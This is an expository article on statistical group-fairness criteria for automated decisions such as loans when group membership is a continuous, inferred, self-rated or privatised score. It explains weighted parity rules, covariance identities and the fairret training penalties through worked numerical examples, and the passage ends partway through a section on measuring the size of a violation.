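# Group fairness when the sensitive attribute is a number: continuous, probabilistic, noisy and private group membership

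## What is group fairness, and why does it assume that everyone belongs to one group?

Group fairness is a family of statistical conditions for judging whether a decision procedure treats some groups of people worse than others. Auditors and researchers apply these conditions to automated decisions in fields such as lending, hiring and criminal justice. To check one, an auditor computes a rate, such as the share of applicants who receive a loan, separately for men and women or for each racial group, and compares the results.

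Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans at a bank that makes its decisions by computer. The bank has some information X about each applicant, such as income and debts. A classifier is a function f that turns this information into a decision D = f(X), where D = 1 means a loan and D = 0 means a refusal. Y is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would default. The sensitive attribute is a trait that should not cause anyone to fare worse, in this case sex, and A denotes an applicant's true category.

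| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 48 | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| Women | 32 | 8 | 8 | 52 |

A real bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the full table exists only in a made-up example like this one.

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, is the condition that every group receives positive decisions at the same rate:

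P(D = 1 | A = woman) = P(D = 1 | A = man)

The upright bar means "among people with". The bank approves 40 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men, so it violates the condition. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) described the same condition as requiring the people who receive a given decision to have the same demographics as the whole population. They also argued that the condition is not enough by itself. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) gave two objections. First, a bank could choose reliable borrowers among the men and careless ones among the women and still satisfy the condition, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. Second, a bank that lent to exactly the 60 men and 40 women who would repay would violate the condition.

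Their alternative, equal opportunity, restricts the comparison to people who merit the positive decision:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = woman) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = man)

The bank lends to 32 of the 40 women who would repay and 48 of the 60 men who would repay. Both rates are 80 per cent, so equal opportunity holds. Equalised odds is stricter because it also requires equal rates among people who would default (the same formula with Y = 0). The bank lends to 8 of the 60 women who would default, about 13 per cent, and to 12 of the 40 men who would default, 30 per cent, so equalised odds fails.

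Predictive parity reverses the order of the question and starts from the people who received a loan:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = woman) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = man)

Positive decisions should be correct equally often in every group. They are here, since 32 of 40 female borrowers and 48 of 60 male borrowers repay, which is 80% in each group.

The bank cannot repair equalised odds and leave the other two results as they are. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an identity that ties the rates together. Let p be the share of a group that would repay, v the share of its positive decisions that are correct, and t the share of its deserving members who get a positive decision. The share of its undeserving members who get one is then

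p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

With v and t both at 0.8, this gives 0.3 for men (p = 0.6) and 0.13 for women (p = 0.4). Only equal values of p would close the gap. Chouldechova used the identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score that rates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The score's maker, Northpointe, answered that high-risk ratings were correct equally often for both groups. In the data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so a score whose high-risk ratings were correct equally often for both had to have unequal error rates.

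So an auditor has to choose, based partly on how far they trust the recorded outcome, Y. Equal opportunity and predictive parity both assume that Y is correct. Demographic parity does not use Y, which Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, consider an advantage in fields such as credit and employment, where reliable records of merit may not exist.

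### The partition behind the formulas

Each of these formulas has a condition such as "A = woman" after the bar. The condition picks out a definite set of applicants only if every applicant either meets it or doesn't. Most of the literature leaves this assumption unstated, but Gajane and Pechenizkiy state that, "for the sake of simplicity", they take the groups to form a partition of the population, which means that each person belongs to exactly one group.

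Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *FAIRRET*, call this setting partition fairness and write it in one-hot coding. The data have one column for each group, and each person has a 1 in a single column and a 0 in all the others. With a column for men and a column for women, a man is (1, 0) and a woman is (0, 1). Let S_k be the entry in column k and let E[...] stand for the average over all applicants. The approval rate of group k is then

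E[S_k D] / E[S_k]

For women this is 40/200 divided by 100/200, or 40 per cent, as before. The rate for equal opportunity becomes E[S_k D Y] / E[S_k Y], and replacing Y by 1 − Y gives the second rate in equalised odds. Predictive parity uses E[S_k D Y] / E[S_k D]. Each formula counts only the people who have a 1 in the column S_k.

When the groups form a partition, so that every applicant counts once, comparing the groups with each other is equivalent to comparing each group with everybody. The bank's overall approval rate of 50 per cent is an average of the rates for men and women, weighted by their numbers, so if the two rates were equal, both would have to equal the overall rate. Buyl and colleagues prove that this holds for every rate of this kind. Without a partition, the two comparisons can give different results. For example, two overlapping groups may have equal approval rates while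 people outside both are approved much less often.

Groups often overlap in real data. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) uses CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which one comment may mention both Christianity and Judaism and so belong to two groups, while another mentions no religion and belongs to none. An analyst can put each comment in exactly one group by treating every combination as a separate group, but some combinations are too rare for their rates to be estimated reliably. This approach doesn't work for an attribute such as age or skin tone, which has no list of categories to combine. An analyst can divide the scale into bands, but must choose where to cut it. The method in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) places the cuts so that the bands of skin tone differ as much as possible in how fairly a classifier treats them. Any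 band still groups people with different values and separates people with similar values on either side of a cut.

### Independence and covariance

Parity can also be defined without groups. Hardt and colleagues define equalised odds as an independence condition, which they note also covers continuous attributes. They then turn to the yes-or-no case, as most later work does.

Two quantities are statistically independent when learning one does not change the probabilities of the other. A bank's decisions are independent of age if the approval rate is the same at every age. Demographic parity requires only this independence, while equalised odds requires it to hold separately among applicants who would repay and among those who would default.

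Covariance is a weaker and more convenient measure. For each person, take the distance of S from its average and the distance of D from its average, and multiply the two; the covariance is the average of these products. An equivalent formula is

cov(S, D) = E[S D] − E[S] E[D]

The covariance between the sensitive attribute S and the loan decision is positive if people with high values of S tend to get loans, negative if they tend not to, and zero if the decisions have no linear trend in S. Correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

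With S = 1 for women and S = 0 for men, the covariance between S and approval at the bank in the table is 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.05. For a yes-or-no attribute, the covariance equals the share of the first group, times the share of the second, times the gap between their approval rates (here 0.5 × 0.5 × −0.2). It is zero exactly when the gap is zero, so zero covariance and independence are equivalent. Hardt and colleagues can therefore describe demographic parity as no correlation between membership and decision without changing its meaning.

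When the attribute is numerical, independence still guarantees zero covariance, but zero covariance no longer guarantees independence. Suppose equal numbers of people aged 30, 50 and 70 apply for a loan, and the bank approves 80 per cent of those aged 50 but only 40 per cent of those aged 30 or 70. The low rates at 30 and 70 cancel out, so the covariance between age and approval is zero even though the approval rate depends on age.

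### Four meanings of a membership score

Some attributes are naturally numbers, while others become numbers because nobody has recorded the category. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 people who work on or near algorithmic fairness, most of them at technology companies. Companies that collected their own data nearly always had age and gender, but few practitioners had race outside employment, healthcare and some financial services. Privacy law, anti-discrimination law and caution within firms all discourage collection. Many people also decline to answer when asked. LinkedIn has the race of about 6 per cent of its US members, from a voluntary survey, according to Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. Those who answer are also a self-selected sample. *Algorithmic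 Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) gives the example of sexual orientation, which people may understandably be reluctant to disclose.

All these cases may produce a column of membership scores, usually between 0 and 1, that give the degree or probability of a person's membership in a group. A score of 0.5 can mean four different things.

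The sensitive attribute may be a measured quantity, such as age. If the bank rescales age so that 20 becomes 0 and 80 becomes 1, an applicant with 0.5 is 50 years old. The applicant's age is certain, and they are "half old" only because of the chosen endpoints. With endpoints of 20 and 100, the same applicant would score 0.375.

The number may be a probability about a definite fact that the bank does not know. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) studies US lenders, many of whom have to show that they do not discriminate by race but are not allowed to require applicants to state it. An analyst can infer race from proxies such as surname and address. In this framework, each applicant has one true category. If the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match real frequencies, then of 100 people with a probability of 0.5, about 50 belong fully to the group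 and the rest do not belong at all. An additional proxy could move an applicant's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 without any change in the applicant.

People state their own degree of identification with a group, and extra data would not resolve it into a single category. Westbrook and Magliozzi (2016), in *Scaling Up*, argue that national surveys should add graded scales of femininity and masculinity to the usual categories, which conceal much variation. *More gender diversity needed in survey questions* (2016) describes a survey of 1,500 US adults in which fewer than a quarter of respondents saw themselves as very feminine and not at all masculine, or the reverse. Pao and Uchikoshi (2026), in *An Adaptation of Gradational Gender Scales in a Japanese Sample*, gave adults in Japan such scales, running from 0 to 6. The most common answer that women gave for femininity, and men for masculinity,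 was 3, the midpoint; in comparable US and European samples the median was generally 5 or 6. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a 3 becomes 0.5, and it is the person's full answer, with no hidden category behind it. The measurement is still imperfect, and Pao and Uchikoshi warn that a habit of choosing midpoints, the translation, and the many skipped answers may explain part of the pattern. Femininity and masculinity are also rated separately, so a person's two rescaled scores need not add up to 1, unlike the probabilities of two exclusive categories.

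Finally, the score may come from a true label that somebody has deliberately scrambled. LinkedIn passes its users' survey answers through randomised response, a procedure that keeps the true answer with a known probability and otherwise substitutes a false one, so no single record is reliable. The output is still a category, but an analyst can use it to calculate the probability that a person belongs to a group. Suppose 100 of 400 people belong to a group, and the procedure reports the truth three times in four. It reports 75 of the 100 members as members, and also 75 of the 300 others, so a person reported as a member has a 0.5 probability of being one. As with inferred race, each person either belongs to the group or doesn't, and the score reflects uncertainty about which. But here the organisation chose the error rate and applied it to everyone, whereas errors in race inferred from an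 address can correlate with income, which also affects who gets a loan.

Suppose the bank now refuses every applicant whose score is 0.5. If the score is a rescaled age, the bank has refused 50-year-olds. If it is a stated identity, the bank has refused people who place themselves in the middle, perhaps including many non-binary people. If it is a calibrated probability, the bank has refused about equal numbers of members and non-members, which is a larger share of the smaller group. In the example of the scrambled labels, the bank has refused 75 per cent of the members and 25 per cent of everybody else.

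## How can a parity rule be written when membership is a number?

The formula for a group's approval rate, E[S_k D] / E[S_k], still works when some entries in the column S_k are 0.8 or 0.3 instead of 1 or 0. Buyl and colleagues therefore keep the formula and allow S_k to be any real number. The examples below mostly use a single column, written S.

### The membership-weighted rate

Suppose four people apply for a loan, each with a membership score for some group.

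| Applicant | Score S | Remainder 1 − S | Decision D |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each applicant counts in proportion to the score, so the second applicant counts as 0.8 of a person. The group has a total weight of 2.1, and the approved applicants account for 1.8 of it. The membership-weighted rate is 1.8/2.1, or 0.857.

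The remainders 1 − S are the applicants' weights in the group's complement, and they sum to 1.9. Approved applicants account for 1.2 of that, so the complement's approval rate is 0.632. The bank approved three of the four applicants, so the overall approval rate is 0.75.

Scores need not lie between 0 and 1. If S is age in years, a 60-year-old counts twice as much as a 30-year-old. The formula fails only when the average score is zero. Each person can also have several scores, such as one for age and one for each ethnic group, and they don't have to add up to 1.

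Buyl and colleagues intend the formula for all four kinds of membership score, but the meaning of the result depends on the kind of score. With inferred race, for instance, the weighted rate can differ from the approval rate of the people who actually belong to the group.

### Why the comparison is with the overall rate

An auditor can compare the rates for men and women, but age doesn't come divided into groups. One solution is to divide it. *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, by Oneto, Donini and Pontil, cuts a continuous attribute into intervals and averages the differences between all pairs of intervals. This method has the drawbacks of any division into intervals.

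Buyl and colleagues instead compare the weighted rate with a value that does not depend on the sensitive attribute, namely the rate for all applicants:

E[S D] / E[S] = E[D]

This is the weighted parity rule for approvals. In the documentation for the fairret software, *Complex Sensitive Features* describes the overall rate as the result of treating the entire dataset as a single group.

The rule has a simple interpretation when S is age. Multiplying both sides by E[S] and dividing by E[D] gives

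E[S D] / E[D] = E[S]

The left side is the average age of approved applicants and the right side is the average age of all applicants, so a bank satisfies the rule when the two are equal. This is a weak requirement, because the bank that favoured 50-year-olds over people aged 30 and 70 meets it.

If scores lie between 0 and 1, we can also compare the group with its complement. This leads to the same conclusion because, as with men and women, the overall rate is an average of the two weighted rates. In the example, the average score is 0.525, so the overall rate is 0.525 × 0.857 + 0.475 × 0.632 = 0.75.

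### The gap identity

The gap between a group and its complement has a short formula. Let p now stand for the average score, E[S]. The complement's average score is then 1 − p, and its share of the approvals is E[D] − E[S D]. The gap is

E[S D]/p − (E[D] − E[S D])/(1 − p)

Putting both terms over the common denominator p(1 − p) gives the numerator

(1 − p) E[S D] − p E[D] + p E[S D] = E[S D] − p E[D]

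This is the covariance between the score and the decision, so

gap = cov(S, D) / (p(1 − p))

Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023) prove this identity in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, a study of inferred race. For the four applicants, E[S D] is 0.45 and p E[D] is 0.525 × 0.75 = 0.394, so the covariance is 0.056. Dividing by 0.525 × 0.475 gives 0.226, which matches 0.857 − 0.632.

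When every score is 0 or 1, p and 1 − p are the two groups' shares of the population, and the identity becomes the familiar relation between covariance and the gap in approval rates. The difference between the group's rate and the overall rate is smaller than the full gap and equals cov(S, D)/p, or 0.107 in the example. All these differences are zero exactly when the covariance is zero, so for approvals the weighted parity rule is equivalent to requiring zero covariance.

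Elzayn and colleagues prove the identity for other fairness conditions too. For equal opportunity, an auditor calculates the covariance and the average score only among applicants who would repay.

### One formula for many definitions

Approval is one of many rates that an auditor might compare. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, showed that many common fairness definitions compare quantities of the same form, which they call linear-fractional: one sum that is linear in the classifier's decisions, divided by another. Buyl and colleagues use a simpler version:

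γ = E[S(α₀ + β₀D)] / E[S(α₁ + β₁D)]

The α and β terms are functions of an applicant's information X and outcome Y, and must not depend on the sensitive attribute or the classifier. In the numerator, a refused applicant counts for α₀ and an approved applicant for α₀ + β₀, each multiplied by the membership score S. The denominator works the same way with α₁ and β₁. Deleting S from both gives the overall value, and the general weighted parity rule requires γ to equal that value for every column of scores.

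To get demographic parity, an analyst counts approved people in the numerator (α₀ = 0, β₀ = 1) and everyone in the denominator (α₁ = 1, β₁ = 0). This gives E[S D]/E[S] again.

Equal opportunity considers only people who would repay, so Y replaces each 1.

Predictive parity has the same numerator as equal opportunity, but its denominator counts everyone the bank approves. A refused applicant adds 0 to that denominator and an approved applicant adds 1, so α₁ = 0 and β₁ = 1.

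Treatment equality requires the ratio of wrong refusals to wrong approvals to be the same in every group. The product (1 − D)Y is 1 for a wrong refusal (Y = 1, D = 0) and 0 otherwise. It expands to Y − YD, so α₀ = Y and β₀ = −Y. Similarly, D(1 − Y) is 1 only for a wrong approval (Y = 0, D = 1), so α₁ = 0 and β₁ = 1 − Y. Unlike the other three quantities, which are probabilities, this ratio can exceed 1.

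Suppose the second of the four applicants would default and the other three would repay. The definitions then give these values:

| Definition | α₀ | β₀ | α₁ | β₁ | Group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.857 | 0.75 |
| Equal opportunity | 0 | Y | Y | 0 | 0.769 | 0.667 |
| Predictive parity | 0 | Y | 0 | 1 | 0.556 | 0.667 |
| Treatment equality | Y | −Y | 0 | 1 − Y | 0.375 | 1 |

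The group is approved more often than applicants in general, both overall and among people who would repay. Its approvals are correct less often, because the one borrower who would default has a score of 0.8. It also has fewer wrong refusals for each wrong approval.

The same form covers equal accuracy, and equal rates of wrong approval among people who would default. An analyst can also restrict demographic parity to applicants with a characteristic that the bank may legitimately consider, such as a minimum income.

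### Why predictive parity needs a fixed value

A fairness condition is easiest to enforce when it is linear in the decisions, meaning that each approval adds a fixed amount to a total that has to reach a set value. Demographic parity is linear because the rule for approvals can take the form

E[(S/E[S] − 1) D] = 0

In the example, approving the first applicant adds 0.905 to the total, the second adds 0.524, the third subtracts 0.429 and the fourth subtracts 1. These amounts depend only on the scores, so the bank can calculate them before making any decisions. The amounts for its three approvals add up to 0.429, and dividing by the four applicants gives the difference of 0.107 from the overall rate. Equal opportunity is linear too, because its denominator contains no decisions.

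Predictive parity has the decisions in its denominator:

E[S D Y] / E[S D] = E[D Y] / E[D]

Under predictive parity, the effect of approving one person depends on who else gets a loan. Celis and colleagues trace this difficulty to what each rule conditions on. Equal opportunity conditions on Y = 1, a fact about the applicant, whereas predictive parity conditions on D = 1, which the classifier determines.

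As a result, mixing two policies that satisfy predictive parity can produce one that doesn't. Suppose the bank with 100 male and 100 female applicants has two policies. Under the first, it approves 80 men and 20 women, and half of those approved in each group repay. Under the second, it approves 10 men and 40 women, and 90 per cent of those approved in each group repay. If the bank tosses a coin for each applicant to choose the policy, it approves on average 45 men, of whom 54 per cent repay, and 30 women, of whom 77 per cent repay. Mixing two policies that satisfy demographic parity in this way would produce a policy that also satisfies it.

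The problem disappears if both policies have the same repayment rate. If 80 per cent of approved men and women repay under each policy, the same is true of any mixture. Buyl and colleagues therefore fix the common value at some number c. The rule for predictive parity becomes

E[S D (Y − c)] = 0

With c = 0.8, approving a person who would repay adds 0.2 times that person's score, and approving a person who would default subtracts 0.8 times the score. The amounts no longer depend on other approvals, so the constraint is linear. The general version is

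E[S(α₀ − cα₁ + (β₀ − cβ₁)D)] = 0

When the groups form a partition, setting each group's value to c also sets the overall value to c. Setting the value for a single column such as age to c does not guarantee this. An analyst who wants both values to equal c can add a second column in which everybody has S = 1.

Fixing c excludes classifiers that would be fair at some other value. Celis and colleagues therefore solve many problems, each with different lower and upper limits on the groups' values, and choose the best resulting classifier, which they prove is approximately optimal. Buyl and colleagues avoid the search by setting c to the current classifier's overall value and updating it during training. They have experimental evidence that this converges, but no proof.

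### Earlier rules based on covariance

Even a linear condition on yes-or-no decisions is hard to use when a classifier is trained by small adjustments. A slight adjustment usually changes no applicant's decision, so the approval rates stay the same and don't show which direction would reduce the gap.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, faced this problem with a US guideline known as the 80 per cent rule, under which one group's rate of positive decisions should be at least 80 per cent of the other's. They replaced the decision with the applicant's signed distance from the classifier's decision boundary, which is positive for approved people and negative for refused ones. The distance changes with every small adjustment. Their constraint keeps the covariance between the sensitive attribute and this distance within a chosen limit:

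−limit ≤ average of (S − E[S]) × distance ≤ limit

For a linear classifier, the distance is a weighted sum of the applicant's features, and training chooses the weights. The covariance is linear in those weights, so the constraint keeps the training problem convex, which means that any solution no small change can improve is the best one overall. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) classes this approach as a linear relaxation, because the classifier's raw score replaces the 0-or-1 decision. The method uses the sensitive attribute only during training, so the bank does not need it when deciding on a new application.

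In an extended version of the work, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019) tested the constraint on 4,000 artificial data points. Without it, the classifier was 87 per cent accurate and approved 33 per cent of one group and 74 per cent of the other. A moderate limit brought the rates to 44 and 62 per cent and lowered accuracy to 82 per cent. A tighter limit brought them to 50 and 51 per cent and lowered accuracy to 74 per cent. When the link between group and outcome was stronger, making the rates nearly equal lowered accuracy from 87 to 60 per cent.

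These results show that the constraint can work, but zero covariance with the distance does not guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose one group has distances of −1, −1 and 2, and another has −2, 1 and 1. Both average zero, but the bank approves one person in the first group and two in the second. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge this and call their measure a proxy. They also state that equal approval rates make the covariance approximately zero, but this is not always true. A group with distances of −1 and 1 and a group with distances of −1 and 5 both have an approval rate of one half, but their average distances are 0 and 2.

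Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness*, used a probability instead of a distance. Their classifier gives each applicant a probability h(X) of approval, and they require

E[S h(X)] − E[S] E[h(X)] = 0

They call this probabilistic demographic parity. If the bank approves each applicant at random with probability h(X), the average of h(X) is the expected approval rate, so for ordinary groups the condition is equivalent to demographic parity. Buyl and De Bie also allow S to be a continuous attribute such as age, and write the condition in the linear form with S/E[S] − 1. They extend it to equalised odds, but their printed formula omits a necessary division by the share of people with the outcome in question. The later linear-fractional form is correct.

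Neither approach gave a practical way to enforce predictive parity. Zafar and colleagues could define a covariance for the share of approvals that turn out wrong, but they could not put it in a form that existing methods solve efficiently. Buyl and De Bie restricted their method to linear conditions, which exclude predictive parity.

### From a rule to a training penalty

A constraint tells the computer to consider only fair classifiers. A penalty lets it consider any classifier but adds a cost for unfairness. Zafar and colleagues had already pointed out that their constrained problem has an equivalent form with penalties. For a neural network, training is not convex even when the fairness constraint is linear, and Buyl and colleagues therefore use a penalty. They minimise

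prediction error + λ × unfairness

The number λ sets the importance of fairness relative to accuracy. At λ = 0, the classifier trains as usual.

To measure unfairness, Buyl and colleagues replace each decision D with the probability h(X), calculate γ for every column of scores, and compare it with the overall value:

violation = |γ / overall γ − 1|

Dividing by the overall value prevents the classifier from reducing its penalty just by lowering everybody's chance of approval. If the four decisions in the example were probabilities, the violation would be 0.857/0.75 − 1 = 0.143 for the group and 0.158 for its complement. One penalty, called Norm, is the length of the vector of violations, which is 0.21 here with the usual Euclidean norm. Another, SmoothMax, gives more weight to the largest violation. Both are zero only when every column satisfies the rule.

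These penalties push all the probabilities within a group up or down by the same amount. Buyl and colleagues also propose projection penalties, which adjust each probability individually. At each training step, the method finds the set of fair probabilities closest to the current ones, with c held at the current overall value, and the penalty is the distance between the two sets. Since c is fixed, the search has only linear constraints, and they found that ten rounds of optimisation approximated the solution well enough.

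The fairret library provides these penalties for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning toolkit. A programmer chooses a rate and a penalty, then adds the result to the ordinary training error. The library stores sensitive attributes as columns of decimal numbers, so a score of 0.8 needs no special treatment.

Groups with equal average probabilities can still have unequal approval rates if the bank later approves everyone above a cut-off. Suppose every member of one group has a probability of 0.6, while half of another group has 0.9 and the other half 0.3. The averages are equal, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the bank approves all of the first group and only half of the second. Buyl and colleagues suggest pushing the probabilities closer to 0 or 1 during training. This brings them closer to the final decisions but weakens the signal that training relies on.

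Buyl and colleagues tested the penalties on four datasets, covering bank marketing, credit card defaults, law students and US incomes. Each had several sensitive attributes, some of them continuous. The neural networks did not receive these attributes as inputs. The penalties greatly reduced violations of demographic parity and equal opportunity with little loss of predictive power, and projection penalties did best. Three existing methods did worse, partly because they could handle only one categorical attribute at a time.

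Predictive parity and treatment equality were much harder to achieve. SmoothMax never increased the violation, but the main projection penalty usually worsened both fairness and predictive power. Overfitting explains part of the difficulty, since SmoothMax reduced violations more consistently on the training data than on new data. Buyl and colleagues concluded in a short 2024 summary of the work that no single penalty is best for every definition and dataset.

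## Which fairness properties does the weighted parity rule keep, and which does it lose?

Buyl and colleagues say their rule offers a weaker form of fairness for continuous attributes. A single covariance determines how much weaker it is and shows when the rule agrees with the standard definitions.

### The exact condition

Let g₀ = α₀ + β₀D be the term in the numerator of a rate and g₁ = α₁ + β₁D the term in the denominator, and let r = E[g₀]/E[g₁] be the overall value. The rule requires

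E[S g₀] / E[S g₁] = r

which is the same as

E[S(g₀ − r g₁)] = 0

The average of g₀ − r g₁ over all applicants is zero, because of how r is defined. When one of two quantities averages zero, the average of their product is their covariance. So, provided that E[S g₁] is not zero, the rule is equivalent to

cov(S, g₀ − r g₁) = 0

For approvals, g₀ is D and g₁ is 1. Subtracting a constant doesn't change a covariance, so the condition becomes cov(S, D) = 0, as before. The score must have zero covariance with Y(D − r) for equal opportunity and with D(Y − r) for predictive parity.

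Buyl and colleagues give a simpler condition. A classifier passes if the score has no linear influence on either term, meaning that cov(S, g₀) and cov(S, g₁) are both zero. This is enough because the covariance in the exact condition equals cov(S, g₀) − r cov(S, g₁). They note that their condition is also necessary for demographic parity, where g₁ is constant, but not in general.

The bank with 100 male and 100 female applicants shows why. Let S be 1 for women and 0 for men. The bank satisfies predictive parity because 80 per cent of borrowers of each sex repay. But women get fewer loans, so the covariance between S and D is −0.05, and fewer women are borrowers who repay, so the covariance between S and DY is −0.04. The bank passes even though neither covariance is zero, because the second is the first multiplied by the repayment rate of 0.8.

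### Agreement with the standard definitions

When the scores are one-hot, the rule agrees with the standard definitions, because comparing each group with everybody is then equivalent to comparing the groups with each other. If every group's rate is c, then E[S_k g₀] = c E[S_k g₁] for every k. Each person's scores add up to 1, so summing these equations over k gives E[g₀] = c E[g₁], which means the overall rate is also c.

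This proof requires each person's scores to add up to 1, but the scores don't have to be 0 or 1. It therefore also covers inferred probabilities of exclusive categories, such as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Separate ratings of femininity and masculinity may add up to any number, so the proof doesn't cover them, and their weighted rates can equal each other while differing from the overall rate.

### People in the middle

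Suppose a bank's applicants fall into three groups of equal size.

| Score S | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 1 | 60% |

The weighted approval rate is (0.5 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.6)/1.5, or 50 per cent. The overall approval rate is also 50 per cent, so the bank passes, even though it approves 30 per cent of people in the middle and 60 per cent of everyone else.

The middle group's approval rate doesn't affect whether the bank passes. In the linear form of the rule, approving a person adds S/E[S] − 1 to a total that must be zero. The average score here is 0.5, so approving a person with a score of 0.5 adds nothing, and the bank could refuse the whole middle group and still pass. In general, approving someone whose score equals the average doesn't change the total, and approving someone whose score is close to the average changes it very little.

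Buyl and colleagues discuss this problem using an example with one column for "man-ness" and another for "woman-ness", where a non-binary person might enter 50 per cent in each. The paper acknowledges that the rule does not capture discrimination aimed specifically at people with 50 per cent, and describes them as half as influential as those with 100 per cent. This is correct for the weighted rate but understates the problem. If the average score is 0.5, approving someone who entered 50 per cent raises the weighted rate and the overall rate by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change.

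An auditor who knows which applicants are non-binary can give them their own column, with a 1 for each of them and a 0 for everyone else. This restores an ordinary group comparison, but it requires enough people. *Social Norm Bias* (2021), a study of algorithms that classify biographies by occupation, searched for biographies with nonbinary pronouns and found more than 20 in only one occupation, professor. There were 21, compared with 10,677 that used "she", and the resulting estimates were too uncertain to interpret.

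The three-group example also shows why unordered categories need separate columns. If an analyst numbers three ethnic groups 1, 2 and 3 in the order of the table, the covariance between these numbers and approval is zero. If the analyst swaps the first two numbers, the covariance becomes positive, although nobody's treatment has changed. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) explains that covariance uses an attribute's numerical values, which have no meaning for categories. One-hot coding avoids the problem by giving each group its own column, which shows that the badly treated group has an approval rate of 30 per cent, against 50 per cent overall.

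The weighted parity rule does not guarantee independence, which *Fairness via Independence* (2024) treats as the definition of demographic parity. A classifier that meets this definition always passes the weighted rule for approvals. It also passes the equal opportunity version if decisions are independent of the score among people who would repay, and the predictive parity version if repayment is independent of the score among people who get loans. Apart from sampling error, a failure is therefore evidence of a real dependence, but a pass rules out only a straight-line trend. Buyl and De Bie had already warned that their linear conditions can miss a non-linear dependence on a continuous attribute.

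Replacing the scores with ranks does not solve the problem. In *Fair Bubble Sort*, Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026) compare every pair of people in a ranking, such as a ranking of job candidates. They treat the ranking as perfectly fair with respect to age if the older person is above the younger one in exactly half of the pairs. They acknowledge that a ranking can meet this standard with middle-aged people at the top and bottom and the youngest and oldest in between. Counting pairs gives the same result for the three groups in the table, because the middle group's disadvantage against the group with 0 cancels its disadvantage against the group with 1. Other measures, including the HGR correlation, detect such patterns, but *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes the HGR correlation as hard to estimate accurately.

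### People in more than one group

The rule checks each column separately, so it can miss unfair treatment of people in a particular combination of groups. Buyl and colleagues illustrate this with four people and two overlapping groups.

| Person | First group | Second group | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

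The average probability is 0.5 in each group and 0.5 overall, so the classifier passes. But the people in exactly one group have a probability of 0.3, while those in both groups or neither have 0.7. If the groups were women and Black applicants, and all other applicants were white, then white women and Black men would fare worst. (The appendix that contains the example gives 0.3 for the person in neither group, but this contradicts its own list of values.)

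All the scores in this example are 0 or 1, so numerical membership is not the cause. An auditor who applies the standard definitions to sex and race separately will miss the same pattern. Treating each combination as a separate group would reveal it, but ten yes-or-no attributes already produce 1,024 combinations.

Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, showed that checking each attribute separately is enough when the attributes are independent of each other, both in the whole population and among the people who receive each decision. Disadvantages then multiply, so if women's approval rate is 0.8 times men's and Black applicants' rate is 0.8 times white applicants', Black women's rate is 0.64 times white men's. If neither attribute has a disadvantaged group, no combination of the two is disadvantaged either.

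The four people satisfy the first condition, since each combination contains a quarter of them. They fail the second because the person in both groups accounts for 35 per cent of expected approvals, not the 25 per cent that independence would give. Molina and Loiseau regard the two conditions as too strong to expect in practice, so an auditor who cares about combinations usually has to measure them.

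When group membership is a numerical score, we must also choose how to calculate the degree to which someone belongs to two groups at once. *Evaluating AI Group Fairness* (Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, 2024) uses fuzzy logic for group membership. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1, and this degree need not be a probability. Fuzzy logic has several versions of "and". If someone has a score of 0.8 for one group and 0.5 for another, multiplying the scores gives 0.4, and taking the smaller one gives 0.5. Another version, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, adds the scores and subtracts 1, with a minimum of zero, which gives 0.3.

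The choice between multiplying the two scores and taking the smaller one can decide whether a classifier passes. Suppose a bank has only two applicants, one with scores of 0.8 and 0.5 and the other with scores of 0.4 and 1. Multiplying gives both applicants the same combined score, 0.4, so the bank's classifier passes however it treats them. Taking the smaller score gives 0.5 and 0.4, and the classifier passes only if it gives both applicants the same chance of approval.

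If the scores are degrees of identification, the data can't show which version is right, and it may be better to ask people directly about the combination. If they are inferred probabilities, the correct value is the probability that the person belongs to both groups. With separate probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, this could be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. It is 0.4 only if the two memberships are independent given the proxies.

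### The size of a violation

An auditor may also want to know how unfair a classifier is. The violation that Buyl and colleagues use, |γ/r − 1|, becomes the following for approvals:

|cov(S, D)| / (E[S] E[D])

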